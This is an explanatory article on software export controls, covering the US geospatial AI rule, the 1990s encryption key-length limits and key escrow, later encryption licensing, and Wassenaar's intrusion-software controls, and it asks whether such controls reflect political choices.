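# Export controls and licence restrictions on software: are they political choices, and is software a neutral tool?

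## What software controls are and what it means to call them political

Software controls are rules that limit who may obtain or use a computer program. Governments impose them through export law and economic sanctions, and vendors and authors impose them through licence terms. The programs affected include strong encryption, chip design tools and, more recently, advanced AI models. Governments usually justify the rules by pointing out that such software is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. People disagree about how much of any given rule is due to that danger and how much to politics, and about whether the rules reveal anything about software itself.

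A program can be sold freely in one country but need a government's permission to be sent to another. In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, restricted exports of a kind of software that trains a neural network to pick out objects, such as vehicles or houses, in satellite pictures and similar images. *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (BIS, 2020) allowed a vendor to sell a copy in Chicago or Toronto without permission, but required the vendor to apply to BIS before sending the same copy to London or Tokyo.

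### From classification to permission

Three US departments share responsibility for these controls, according to Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025). The Treasury runs economic sanctions, which target particular countries and parties. The State Department controls weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use items, including most commercial software, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover everything located in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign products that contain American parts or derive from American technology. Whether a covered item requires a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end use and the end user, according to the bureau's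 *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024).

An exporter therefore begins by classifying the program against BIS's Commerce Control List, which describes goods, software and technology by their technical features. The geospatial entry covered a program only if it performed four functions. It had to let the user mark objects on screen to collect positive and negative samples, and even out differences of scale, colour and rotation among the positive ones. It also had to train a deep convolutional neural network (a pattern-recognition system common in image analysis) on those samples, and use the trained network to find the objects. According to *Artificial Intelligence Software Controlled for Export, Including to Foreign National Employees*, a guide to the rule by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a program that lacked even one of these functions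 was probably not covered, but separate programs that together performed all four probably were. Software that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99 and usually needs no licence.

The exporter next considers the destination, the customer and the purpose. The destination alone determined whether the geospatial program needed a licence, because the requirement applied everywhere except Canada. The exporter could then look for a licence exception, which is a standing permission for a class of transactions. BIS allowed only one, for shipments by or to the US government. Everyone else had to file an application with technical specifications and wait for BIS to decide each case. If BIS approves an application, it grants an export licence, which is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad or release it to a foreigner. This is different from a software licence,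 which is the contract or copyright permission under which a vendor or author lets someone use a program.

Software can be exported without anything physical crossing a border. Emailing controlled data to another country counts as a transfer, just as shipping a computer that holds it does (Bromley and Maletta, *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, 2018). Under the EAR, a company in the United States also makes a "deemed export" when it releases source code, the human-readable text of a program, to a foreign person. The export is treated as going to the country of that person's latest citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not cover object code, the version that machines run. A Chicago firm could therefore let a French engineer on a work visa use the geospatial program, but it needed an export licence before showing her the source code.

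The EAR do not apply to most published software. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software counts as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. The regulation gives no reason for this, but two seem plausible. Requiring a licence to send someone a file does not keep it from him if he can download it himself. Controls on publication also conflict with legal protections for speech and information, and Congress has exempted some informational materials from export rules. BIS still controls files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun, and it controls published encryption software until its source code meets extra conditions.

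Under this exclusion, a program that a company keeps to itself may need an export licence, while a program on a public website that does exactly the same thing does not. Capability cannot explain the difference. The likelier explanation is that controlling the public program would achieve nothing.

### Controls on the item and controls on the user

The geospatial rule was an item-based control, which means it applied because of what the software could do, whoever the customer was. The key-length limits that the United States once set on encryption exports worked the same way. An end-user or end-use control depends on who will use the software, or for what. One example is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. In the December 2024 text, an exporter needs a licence for any item under the EAR, even a commercial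 spreadsheet program, that it knows is for a military user or military use in Russia or Belarus. BIS's policy is to refuse these applications, except those for food and medicine, which it reviews case by case. For Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela, the same regulation covers a narrower list of items.

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury helps exporters identify such users by naming some of them on public lists. A listed organisation can petition to be removed. The lists are incomplete, and exporters remain responsible for spotting most military users that the committee has missed.

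BIS can also require an export licence for a particular transaction without publishing a rule, by sending the company an is-informed letter. Under the military end-use regulation, it can do so when there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach a military user. BIS may give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. Ignoring the letter carries the same penalties as breaking any other licence requirement. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) quotes a lawyer who was seeing "more and more of this". In 2022 BIS sent such letters to chip companies before it issued its general chip rule that October.

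The obvious argument for the letters is speed, since a published proposal gives buyers months to stock up. But outsiders don't see the letters or the reasons for them, and a rival that received no letter may keep selling the same product to the same customer unless some other rule stops it.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who calls a software control political may mean only that restricting software is a political act. That is hard to deny, since a government is using public power to decide who may have something, even if engineers wrote every line of the rule. It is also not very informative, because limits on pesticide in food are political in the same sense.

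More often, the complaint is that a restriction's content reflects political interests more than technical facts. How far this is true depends on the evidence for each rule. It can even vary between parts of one rule, for example if engineers drew up the list of features and diplomats drew up the list of countries.

A bolder claim is that software itself is not neutral. This contradicts the neutrality thesis, the view that a tool carries no values of its own, so only its use can be good or bad. Philosophers argue over that thesis mostly on grounds unrelated to export law.

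A restriction can be entirely political without reflecting anything about the program. If the Russian army cannot buy a spreadsheet, the reason is who the buyer is. A program with its maker's preferences built into it may also face no restriction anywhere. Item-based controls are more relevant to whether software is neutral, because they pick out features of the software. The geospatial entry even applied only to software "specially designed" for its task, so the designers' purpose matters. Still, a regulator may worry about a feature solely because of what some people will do with it, and someone who firmly believes that tools are neutral could support the same rule.

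### Signs of a political choice

Political interests may have shaped the content of a rule if it gives officials wide discretion, changes when the technical facts have not, sorts users by alliance or nationality, or is traded for something unrelated. None of these signs is conclusive.

Discretion is the easiest to find. According to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, BIS has always had the authority to impose controls for national security and foreign policy reasons without agreement from other countries. For the geospatial program it relied on a standard formula, that the software may offer "a significant military or intelligence advantage" or that "foreign policy reasons justify control". Because either reason is enough, officials never have to name a danger. The rule took effect on the day it was published, and BIS invited comments only afterwards. Discretion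 leaves room for politics, but officials may also use it to make careful technical judgements.

A change in the rules is better evidence of a political choice, provided one takes account of the relevant facts, including what foreign suppliers can offer. A government that drops a control once equivalent products are on sale elsewhere is responding to a technical change, even though the software itself is the same.

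Export controls on hardware often sort buyers by alliance. Until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security let exporters ship certain drones without a licence only to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* describes a rule that requires an export licence for advanced computing items if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, wherever the buyer itself operates. In June 2026 a US order similarly sorted people by nationality, barring foreigners from two AI models. Defenders of such rules reply that nationality is evidence of risk, since a company that answers to a hostile government is more likely to hand the product over. That may well be right, but deciding which governments are hostile takes political rather than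 technical judgement.

A trade is the most revealing of the four. Suppose a government lifts a restriction on a program in return for minerals or lower tariffs. The deal does not reduce any danger the program posed. That danger may have been real, but officials have shown that they will accept it in exchange for something else.

### What a technical justification would need

If technical risk fully explained a restriction, the restriction would be based on a specific harm and a software capability relevant to that harm. Few comparable products would be available from suppliers outside the control (low foreign availability), and the control would work in practice.

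Two official texts contain versions of this test. One is section 4817 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the US government identifies "emerging and foundational technologies" for control. The other is the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Comp. of Best Practice Documents* (2018), which contains criteria for choosing dual-use items. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty states that since 1996 has agreed common lists of arms and dual-use items, which each state applies through its own law. Its members include Russia but not China, as its *Control Lists* page shows.

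| A technical case needs | Section 4817 | Wassenaar criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A specific harm | Technology "essential to the national security of the United States" | A contribution to military capabilities |
| A capability that matters to it | No separate requirement | The item is a "major or key" element in those capabilities, and a clear, objective specification is possible |
| Little foreign availability | Development of the technology in foreign countries | Availability outside the member states |
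| A control that works | Effectiveness in limiting the spread of the technology abroad | Ability to control exports effectively |

The American criteria are looser than they look, because officials must "take into account" the factors in the statute but no factor has a threshold that must be met. One factor, not shown in the table, is the effect of a control on the technology's development in the United States, which has more to do with domestic industry than with harm abroad. When Commerce decides how strict a control should be, it must consider which countries already face US export restrictions and who the likely users are, so the law itself requires some sorting by country. The statute also allows interim controls "by informing a person", meaning by letter. Wassenaar's criteria deal more with the hardware and code themselves, although its members reserve the right to restrict exports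 "for other reasons of public policy".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division* studies how mature a technology is, how far the United States leads in it and who else can supply it, but it is less certain what such studies can establish about software. In *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, Evans (2009) found that international controls assume governments can know whom to target, can stop technology from crossing borders and can define what they are controlling. He found that all three assumptions have long competed with a view of technology as something to sell. Bromley and Maletta add that in past cases of weapons proliferation, transfers of software and technical data often had limited effect unless expert help, and frequently controlled physical goods, came with them. They also found that EU states differ over whether a particular program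 is controlled, even though they share one regulation. These differences need not be political, because the wording of control lists is hard to interpret.

In a detailed note written as a law student, Cremean treats the factors in section 4817 as a three-part test and argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. She thinks this is why US agencies had imposed so few such controls by 2025.

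The geospatial rule meets these standards only in part. Its four features are precise, and software that finds vehicles from above has plain military value. But the notice named no specific harm and included no assessment of foreign suppliers, and a control that one country imposes alone does little if others sell the same thing. BIS said that the government planned to propose the control to Wassenaar. In the meantime it renewed the rule, most recently in its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* gives 6 January 2023 as the date on which the software would drop to EAR99 unless BIS reissued or reclassified the entry, and it records no later renewal. The four features had not changed in the three years to that date, but foreign supply may have, or the other Wassenaar states may have declined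 to adopt the control.

An application to sell in London went to the same office, under the same heading, as one to sell in Beijing, so the choice of countries did not simply follow alliances. BIS could still treat the two differently when it decided each case, but the public would not have seen it do so.

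## How the United States limited encryption exports by key length

For most of the 1990s, whether an American company could sell an encryption program abroad depended largely on the length of the program's key. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a string of ones and zeros called bits, can read it. A company could usually export a mass-market program with a 40-bit key, but it generally needed a State Department licence to export the same program with a longer key. This item-based control was much simpler to apply than the later geospatial rule.

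### Encryption as a munition

Until the 1970s, cryptography in the United States was mostly the domain of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own. The commercial market was small and the government kept the best techniques secret, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The State Department's Munitions List covers items that are "inherently military in character", regardless of their intended use, and encryption seemed to fit. CoCom, the Western committee that the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced, also restricted encryption as a munition during the Cold War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

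As businesses began to want encryption too, the government gradually relaxed the rules. Before 1983 every export needed its own licence. By 1990 the State Department had transferred control of all products that only check who sent a message or whether anyone has altered it to the Commerce Department. Later it also exempted encryption of any strength in products meant only for banking or money transactions, but it kept control of most products that could hide a message's content.

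After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council committee concluded that the controls had two main purposes. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption, although intelligence officials accepted that they would lose ground in the long run. The second was to let the government watch and influence what companies were building, since any vendor that wanted to export had to show officials its product.

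### The 40-bit limit

The best-known threshold came from a 1992 agreement between the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. Mass-market programs could move to Commerce's more lenient list if they used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with 40-bit keys and users could not change the encryption. Key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, was also capped, at 512 bits. That limit was higher because key exchange often relies on a different kind of mathematics, which needs much longer numbers for the same protection.

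To check compliance, the State Department sent the vendor some data and a random key. The vendor encrypted the data, and the product qualified automatically if the result was correct. The test was highly objective, but the State Department had published the conditions in its own newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment.

Export approval also depended on who the customer was. The State Department generally granted licences to export stronger encryption to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to banks, including foreign ones. A bank in Frankfurt could therefore usually get stronger encryption than a newspaper in the same city.

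### How long it takes to search every key

Anyone who intercepts an encrypted message can try every possible key until one works. A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>n</sup> possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, used such a search to break the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key that the US government had adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data. EFF's machine, built for less than $250,000, found a key in 56 hours. EFF put the machine's speed at more than 88 billion keys a second, while Rambus' *DES Key Search* puts it at more than 92 billion. At 90 billion keys a second, a full search of 2<sup>40</sup> keys (about 1.1 trillion) takes roughly 12 seconds. The other times in the table also come from dividing the number of keys by this speed.

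| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | US export treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 12 seconds | Mass-market programs from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 9 days | From the end of 1996 with a key-recovery plan, and from the end of 1998 without one |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 6.5 years | Mass-market products from January 2000, under a limit that Wassenaar set in 1998 |
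| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> years | Most non-government buyers from January 2000 |

On average, a search finds the key halfway through. EFF was lucky and found its key after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. The machine could attack only DES, so the times are also just a guide for other ciphers.

Each extra bit makes a key twice as hard to break, and there is no sudden jump in difficulty at 40 or 56 bits. Whether a key is long enough depends on how much computing power the eavesdropper can afford. A hundred machines like EFF's could have searched all 64-bit keys in about 24 days. They would have cost at most $25 million and probably much less, since most of the cost of the first machine went on research and design. That would have been too much for most criminals but easily affordable for a large intelligence agency. Even a billion such machines would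 have needed more than 100 billion years to search all 128-bit keys.

A rich state could therefore break keys at the export limits of 40, 56 and 64 bits, but not 128-bit keys. Nobody outside the government knew exactly what the NSA could break. EFF reported that officials had denied that governments could read DES messages, or had said that reading one would take multimillion-dollar computer networks months. But the limits fit the state's ability to read messages much better than they fit any natural line between safe and dangerous software.

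### Key escrow and the Lotus Notes compromise

The government was willing to accept longer keys if the authorities could obtain copies of them. In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used DES, which could have made court-approved wiretaps useless. The White House responded in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA cipher and key escrow. Under key escrow, someone other than the user holds a spare key, which the authorities can obtain when the law allows. Almost all the written comments on the proposal were hostile, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. In 1995 it offered to ease export controls on software with 64-bit keys if the keys were held in escrow.

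Lotus, a subsidiary of IBM, found a different compromise in January 1996 for Lotus Notes, its program for office email and shared documents. Customers in North America already had 64-bit keys, but customers abroad were limited to 40 bits. *Differential Workfactor Cryptography*, the company's explanation posted by Kaufman (1996), describes the new system. The international edition chose a random 64-bit key for each document, encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key that the US government had supplied, and attached the result to the document. Only the government had the matching private key, so it could recover the 24 bits and search for the remaining 40.

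At the speed of EFF's machine, the government would have needed at most 12 seconds to read a document. Anyone else would have needed up to 6.5 years, or about 17 million times as much work. To stop people from deleting the attachment, the recipient's copy of Notes refused to decrypt the document if the attachment was missing or wrong. Kaufman did not name the agency, but EE Times' *Lotus, NSA sing in same key* (1996) identified it as the NSA.

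The deal is the clearest evidence that the limit was meant to let the NSA read foreigners' documents. Officials agreed to let foreign customers have a program as strong as the American one against criminals, business rivals and their own governments, because the NSA could still read the documents. They would have had no reason to agree if they had thought strong encryption was too dangerous for foreigners to have at all.

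Lotus was unhappy with the arrangement. IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996) quotes Lotus developer Ray Ozzie: "We were desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution". He said customers had told the company that without better protection it could no longer call Notes secure. Their concern was reasonable, since in December 1995 a Massachusetts company had reported breaking a 40-bit key in less than eight days on one $83,000 computer.

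### The 1996 order and the promise of key recovery

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Programs designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List. In *Encryption Export Policy* (White House, 1996), Clinton cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the value of the market to the US economy. He also wrote that encryption abroad could still endanger national security.

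Moving encryption licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department changed less than it appeared to. State could ignore foreign availability when deciding on an export licence, whereas the law required Commerce to consider it. The executive order that accompanied the move, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), cancelled that requirement for encryption, though Commerce could still take foreign products into account. Clinton declared that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign suppliers, and that officials could not discuss the facts in public or in court without revealing secrets. The order also gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a vote on export licences for encryption.

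That removed one of the main tests of a technical justification. There was a reasonable argument for doing so, since a control meant to cause delay can work even if some alternatives exist. Most people used whatever encryption came with their software, and most of that software was American. But the government kept its evidence secret, so outsiders could not check whether the argument was true.

The new rules, which Commerce published in the Federal Register (1996) on 30 December, favoured key recovery. Key recovery was a broader version of key escrow that let the authorities obtain a key or the readable text without the user's help. After a single review, a company could export products with key recovery, using keys of any length, to every country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

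A company could also export ordinary 56-bit products for two years if it promised to help build the key-recovery system. It had to submit a business and marketing plan, and Commerce checked its progress against agreed milestones every six months. A company with an approved plan could export freely, while a rival selling an identical 56-bit program had to apply case by case. The government was trading export permission for cooperation, although the cooperation was at least related to the risk, since the government hoped to be able to read what the next generation of products encrypted.

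In the order, Clinton also wrote that the government controlled encryption software because of its "functional capacity" and not because of any information it contained. This distinction mattered in the lawsuits then under way over source code.

### Who wanted the controls and who opposed them

In *Encryption*, Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration (the forerunner of BIS) set out the security case, which was largely the NSA's and the FBI's. It argued that terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide their plans, and that the more widely such products spread, the harder it would be for the government to get vital information. This is a real harm, and the rules controlled the feature that causes it. Kaufman, whose company opposed the rules, conceded that they had worked in one important way, because most communications worldwide were still unencrypted.

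Software companies replied that the rules cost them sales and also made products worse at home. Building separate versions for Americans and foreigners was impractical, so the export limit tended to weaken both. The companies also said that foreign competitors were already selling strong encryption. The National Research Council treated the harm to US businesses as a cost to be weighed against the benefit of reducing the use of encryption abroad.

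The two sides disagreed most sharply about foreign availability. The Bureau of Export Administration cited a December 1997 survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems, which counted 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries and 963 American ones. The bureau replied that American products were better on the whole and still dominated the market. But it admitted that few if any customers checked the quality of the encryption before buying, which suggests that lower quality would not have put many of them off. According to EFF, Trusted Information Systems had also found DES in 281 foreign products, so foreign customers could already buy 56-bit encryption elsewhere. The bureau's answer about market share is stronger, because a customer who wanted a particular American word processor or email program could not get it from a German encryption company.

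The Bureau of Export Administration reported that it received 1,753 applications to export encryption in the 1998 fiscal year, approved 1,575, denied 13 and returned the rest without a decision. Companies had good reason not to apply for exports they expected the government to reject, so the low number of denials may understate the damage the controls did. The figures also fit the committee's view that one purpose of the process was to learn about products and influence them.

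Civil-liberties groups cared more about surveillance than sales. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) warned in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that key recovery would create a worldwide system of government surveillance without privacy safeguards. It added that international messages would remain vulnerable because the main American vendors had to follow the export rules. EFF argued that officials had misled the public about how easily DES could be broken, and built its machine to prove how easy it was. It published the design only on paper because posting it on the internet might have been a crime under the same export controls.

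### From 56 bits to no limit

On 31 December 1998, when the two years were up, Commerce dropped the demand for key-recovery plans. The new rule in the Federal Register (1998) let companies export 56-bit products to all but the same seven countries after a technical review. It also removed the limit on key length for some customers, including the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and insurers, health organisations and online merchants in approved countries.

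These exemptions came with detailed conditions. An online shop could use the strongest encryption to take orders and sell airline tickets, but not for general messaging. Health organisations qualified, but foreign military ones and foreign drug manufacturers did not. The same program could be acceptable or not depending on the customer's line of business, so the rule had become partly an end-user and end-use control.

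In December 1998, the 33 governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement negotiated a common limit. They would leave mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits uncontrolled and review exports of stronger ones under their national rules. This relaxed controls for the United States but could tighten them for some other members, because Wassenaar's earlier rules had not restricted mass-market encryption software at all. The United States had been urging other countries to adopt controls comparable to its own, and its special envoy, Ambassador David Aaron, had been working on a common approach.

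The US government stopped using key length as the main test a year later. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, companies could export encryption of any strength to non-government customers after a technical review. They could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments, but still needed an export licence to sell them other encryption products. Programmers could post most open-source encryption code online if they told the bureau where to find it. The seven countries remained excluded.

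### Why the government changed course

Technical progress had made the old limits look inadequate. In January 1999, EFF's machine, which had already found a DES key in 1998, and nearly 100,000 ordinary computers found another in 22 hours and 15 minutes, testing 245 billion keys a second, according to EFF (1999). The government itself had begun looking for a replacement for DES in 1997, with keys of 128 to 256 bits, so it could hardly tell foreign customers that 56 bits was enough while recommending longer keys to Americans.

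But this does not explain why the government stopped limiting key length. Faster computers made 56-bit keys easier to break, but 128-bit keys were as much of an obstacle to the NSA in 2000 as in 1996. If the government wanted to keep messages readable, the natural response would have been to raise the limit a little, as Wassenaar had done.

Commercial pressure explains the timing better. The Commerce Department's account, *Encryption Policy* (2000), gives market demand and advances in technology as reasons for revising the policy, along with privacy, national security and law enforcement. It also says the government had promised not to let American exporters fall behind when the European Union freed trade in encryption among its members. In October 2000 Commerce loosened the rules again to match the European ones. Congress was also applying pressure. Three House committees had approved versions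 of a bill to relax the controls, although two others had produced much more restrictive versions, and the bill never became law. A federal appeals court had also ruled against part of the controls in May 1999.

An export control does less good when buyers can turn to foreign competitors, so in that sense the government was responding to technical facts as well as to companies. However, foreign products had been on sale for years. In 1996 Clinton ordered that officials need not consider them, and Commerce was still playing them down in its report on 1998. The biggest change by 2000 was the government's political choice to give foreign products more weight.

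The government could no longer keep strong encryption from most foreign customers, but it could still find out what they were buying, because exporters had to submit most new products for review. Exporters sent one copy of the application to Commerce and another to an address at Fort Meade in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. The administration had also announced a technical centre, run by the FBI, to help police deal with encryption, and companies had agreed to explain their technology to law enforcement.

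### The weak ciphers that stayed behind

In the 1990s, the designers of SSL and TLS, the protocols that protect web connections, included weak "export-grade" options so that products could comply with US law. These options capped key exchange at 512 bits, as the 1992 deal had. Many website operators left them on for compatibility long after the rules changed.

In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues in France had discovered. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website changed the browser's request for normal encryption into one for the export-grade version. The site sent back a 512-bit key, which some browsers accepted because of a bug, even though they had not requested it. An attacker who had broken that key could read and alter the traffic. By 2016 breaking a 512-bit key cost about $100, according to *A Retrospective on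 the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016).

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that, on 3 March, 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted the export-grade option, as did 9.6% of those at the million most popular web addresses. An attack also needed a vulnerable browser, but many were vulnerable, including Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome. The exposed sites included those of the NSA and the White House, and the FBI's page for tips from the public, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015).

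Logjam, described later that year, used a similar trick against Diffie-Hellman, another method of key exchange. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself. The server signed its 512-bit numbers but not the choice of export-grade encryption, so the browser could not tell that anyone had interfered. The difficulty of breaking the exchange depends on a large prime number, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) report in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that after about a week of calculations for that prime, they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. They also found that 8.4% of the 539,000 secure sites among the top million addresses were vulnerable.

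Adrian argues, probably correctly, that FREAK would never have existed if the government had lifted the export rules before engineers designed the protocols. But the rules were not the only cause. Programmers made the mistakes that let browsers accept weak keys, and website operators had 15 years to turn off the old options. Many did so quickly once FREAK was announced. Within a week, the share of trusted servers that accepted export-grade RSA, the option FREAK exploited, fell from 36.7% to 6.5%. A year later it was 1.8%.

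## Encryption and hacking tools since 2000: from what the software does to who uses it

BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* still requires American companies to get an export licence to send strong encryption software to any country except Canada, and it gives much the same reason as Clinton's 1996 order. But most exporters never have to apply, because a standing permission called License Exception ENC covers most encryption products, and consumer programs leave the encryption controls altogether once the seller or BIS has classified them.

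The United States loosened its controls on encryption software gradually. A June 2002 rule (Federal Register 2002) let programs with keys longer than 64 bits count as mass-market products for the first time, after a 30-day review. A June 2010 rule ended prior review for less sensitive products. In March 2021 BIS dropped most of the reporting requirements for mass-market products, according to *Spring Cleaning* (2021), a note by the law firm Goodwin. These changes benefited foreign governments much less than they did ordinary customers.

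### How a messaging app leaves the United States

Suppose a small American firm sells a messaging app through the phone app stores. The app uses AES, the published cipher that replaced DES, with 256-bit keys. The firm first checks whether the control list covers the app. The list includes programs that keep data secret with a shared key longer than 56 bits, which was the old export limit, and the app's keys are well above that length.

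The firm then checks whether the app is a mass-market product, which BIS describes as typically a consumer product sold in shops or online. Buyers must also be able to install it without much help, and must not be able to change its encryption easily. The app qualifies, so the firm moves it to a less restrictive entry on the list without asking BIS and can start selling it to most of the world that day.

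Under BIS's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, the firm does not have to report the app either, though it must keep records that BIS can request. The annual reports, due each 1 February, now mainly cover components such as chips and products that are not mass-market. ENC does not apply to embargoed countries such as Cuba and North Korea, or to Iran, for which the Treasury has a separate general licence covering communication tools.

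If the firm gives the app away, the EAR may not apply to it at all. BIS gives the example of a free phone app with encryption, which falls outside the regulations once the developer has classified it and made it publicly available. Public source code is also outside the regulations. Since 2021, developers have had to tell BIS and the NSA where they post such code only if it uses "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means proprietary or unpublished methods.

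A firm that invents its own secret cipher must send BIS a classification request with answers to a technical questionnaire, and for most countries it must wait 30 days before exporting. BIS can pause the wait to ask for more information, and a reviewer at the NSA also examines the request. A wish to know what encryption foreigners are using, one of the controls' purposes in the 1990s, explains this extra scrutiny better than fear of strong encryption does, because home-made ciphers are often weaker than AES, which experts have tried to break for decades without success.

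### Stricter terms for foreign governments

If a foreign army orders its own version of the app, the firm needs an export licence unless the army belongs to one of 36 favoured countries, because software customised for a government counts as more sensitive under ENC. The table compares customers in Brazil with the parliament of France. Of the two countries, only France is on the favoured list.

| Product | Private firm in Brazil | Brazil's national archives | Brazil's parliament | France's parliament |
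|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-market messaging app | No export licence | No export licence | No export licence | No export licence |
| Encryption for large networks | Allowed after 30 days | Allowed after 30 days | Export licence | Allowed on filing |
| App with encryption built to the buyer's specification | Allowed after 30 days | Export licence | Export licence | Allowed on filing |
| Code-breaking software | Allowed after 30 days | Export licence | Export licence | Export licence |

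The 30 days run from the date the firm submits its classification request, and "on filing" means as soon as it has done so. For most of these products, the seller must also tell BIS twice a year who bought them and how many they bought. The rule is stricter for software with an "open cryptographic interface", which lets the buyer plug in its own cipher. According to BIS's *When a license is required*, exporting it to any customer outside the favoured countries, including a private one, requires a licence.

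BIS treats the archives and the parliament differently because it divides foreign public bodies into two groups. Its *Government end users* lists weather services, post offices, museums, public libraries, departments of "pilgrimage and religious affairs" and local police as less sensitive. The more sensitive group includes armies, intelligence agencies, legislatures, supreme courts, central banks, prisons and foreign ministries. According to BIS, before September 2016 exporters needed a licence to sell these products to any government body outside the favoured countries.

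The list gives no reason for where BIS drew the line. Military risk explains why armies are on it, and a prison or national police force might use the equipment against the country's own people. But it is hard to see how a central bank or parliament becomes dangerous by encrypting its network. A foreign intelligence service would, however, very much like to read their messages. The division therefore looks like a continuation of the 1990s policy, with controls based on who the user is instead of how long the key is.

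Trade did much to shape the list of favoured countries. When Commerce matched the EU's looser rules in October 2000, it stopped distinguishing between government and private customers in the EU and eight other countries, including Japan and Switzerland (Federal Register, 2000). BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 740* now lists all 27 EU members and nine other countries. It includes Austria and Switzerland, which are neutral, but not South Korea, which has a defence treaty with the United States.

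The restrictions have limited reach. A foreign minister anywhere outside the embargoed countries can download the same encrypted messaging app as any member of the public. Exporters still need permission mainly for software and equipment that protect a whole ministry or national network.

### Why Wassenaar added intrusion software

Encryption controls were meant to stop foreigners from hiding information, and in December 2013 the Wassenaar states added controls on software used to take information from them.

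Several European companies had sold surveillance products to repressive governments. During the 2011 uprisings, protesters entered the offices of Egypt's state security service and found an offer to sell it FinFisher, spyware from the Gamma group. The French company Amesys had supplied Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with a system for monitoring internet traffic. Britain proposed a control on spyware, and France proposed one on systems that monitor whole networks.

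The members defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to either extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that it would carry out instructions from outside. This definition describes spyware well, but it also covers exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw. Security researchers routinely write exploits to show that a flaw is real.

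The members tried to avoid this problem by leaving intrusion software itself uncontrolled. They controlled the systems for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with it, such as the console a police officer uses to infect a suspect's phone and read the data it sends back. But they also controlled the technology for developing intrusion software. In export law, "technology" includes technical information, so this part of the entry could cover a written explanation of how to break into a program.

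### What went wrong with the 2015 US draft

In May 2015 BIS proposed to require a licence to export these items to any country except Canada. It planned generally to refuse licences for products that could use zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no fix yet.

A researcher in Texas who finds a flaw in a German company's browser needs to tell the company how to exploit it, or the company may not be able to reproduce and fix it. Under the draft, that email could have needed an export licence. Because of the deemed-export rule, a conversation between American and Indian colleagues in the same office could have needed one too. Users would have remained exposed while researchers waited for permission. Google warned that it might need thousands, or even tens of thousands, of export licences.

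This objection was stronger than the usual complaint about lost sales, because the control would have damaged what it was supposed to protect. The United States received more than 250 comments and did not adopt the draft. Bromley and Maletta describe how the industry's response led the government to delay the control and seek new wording from Wassenaar.

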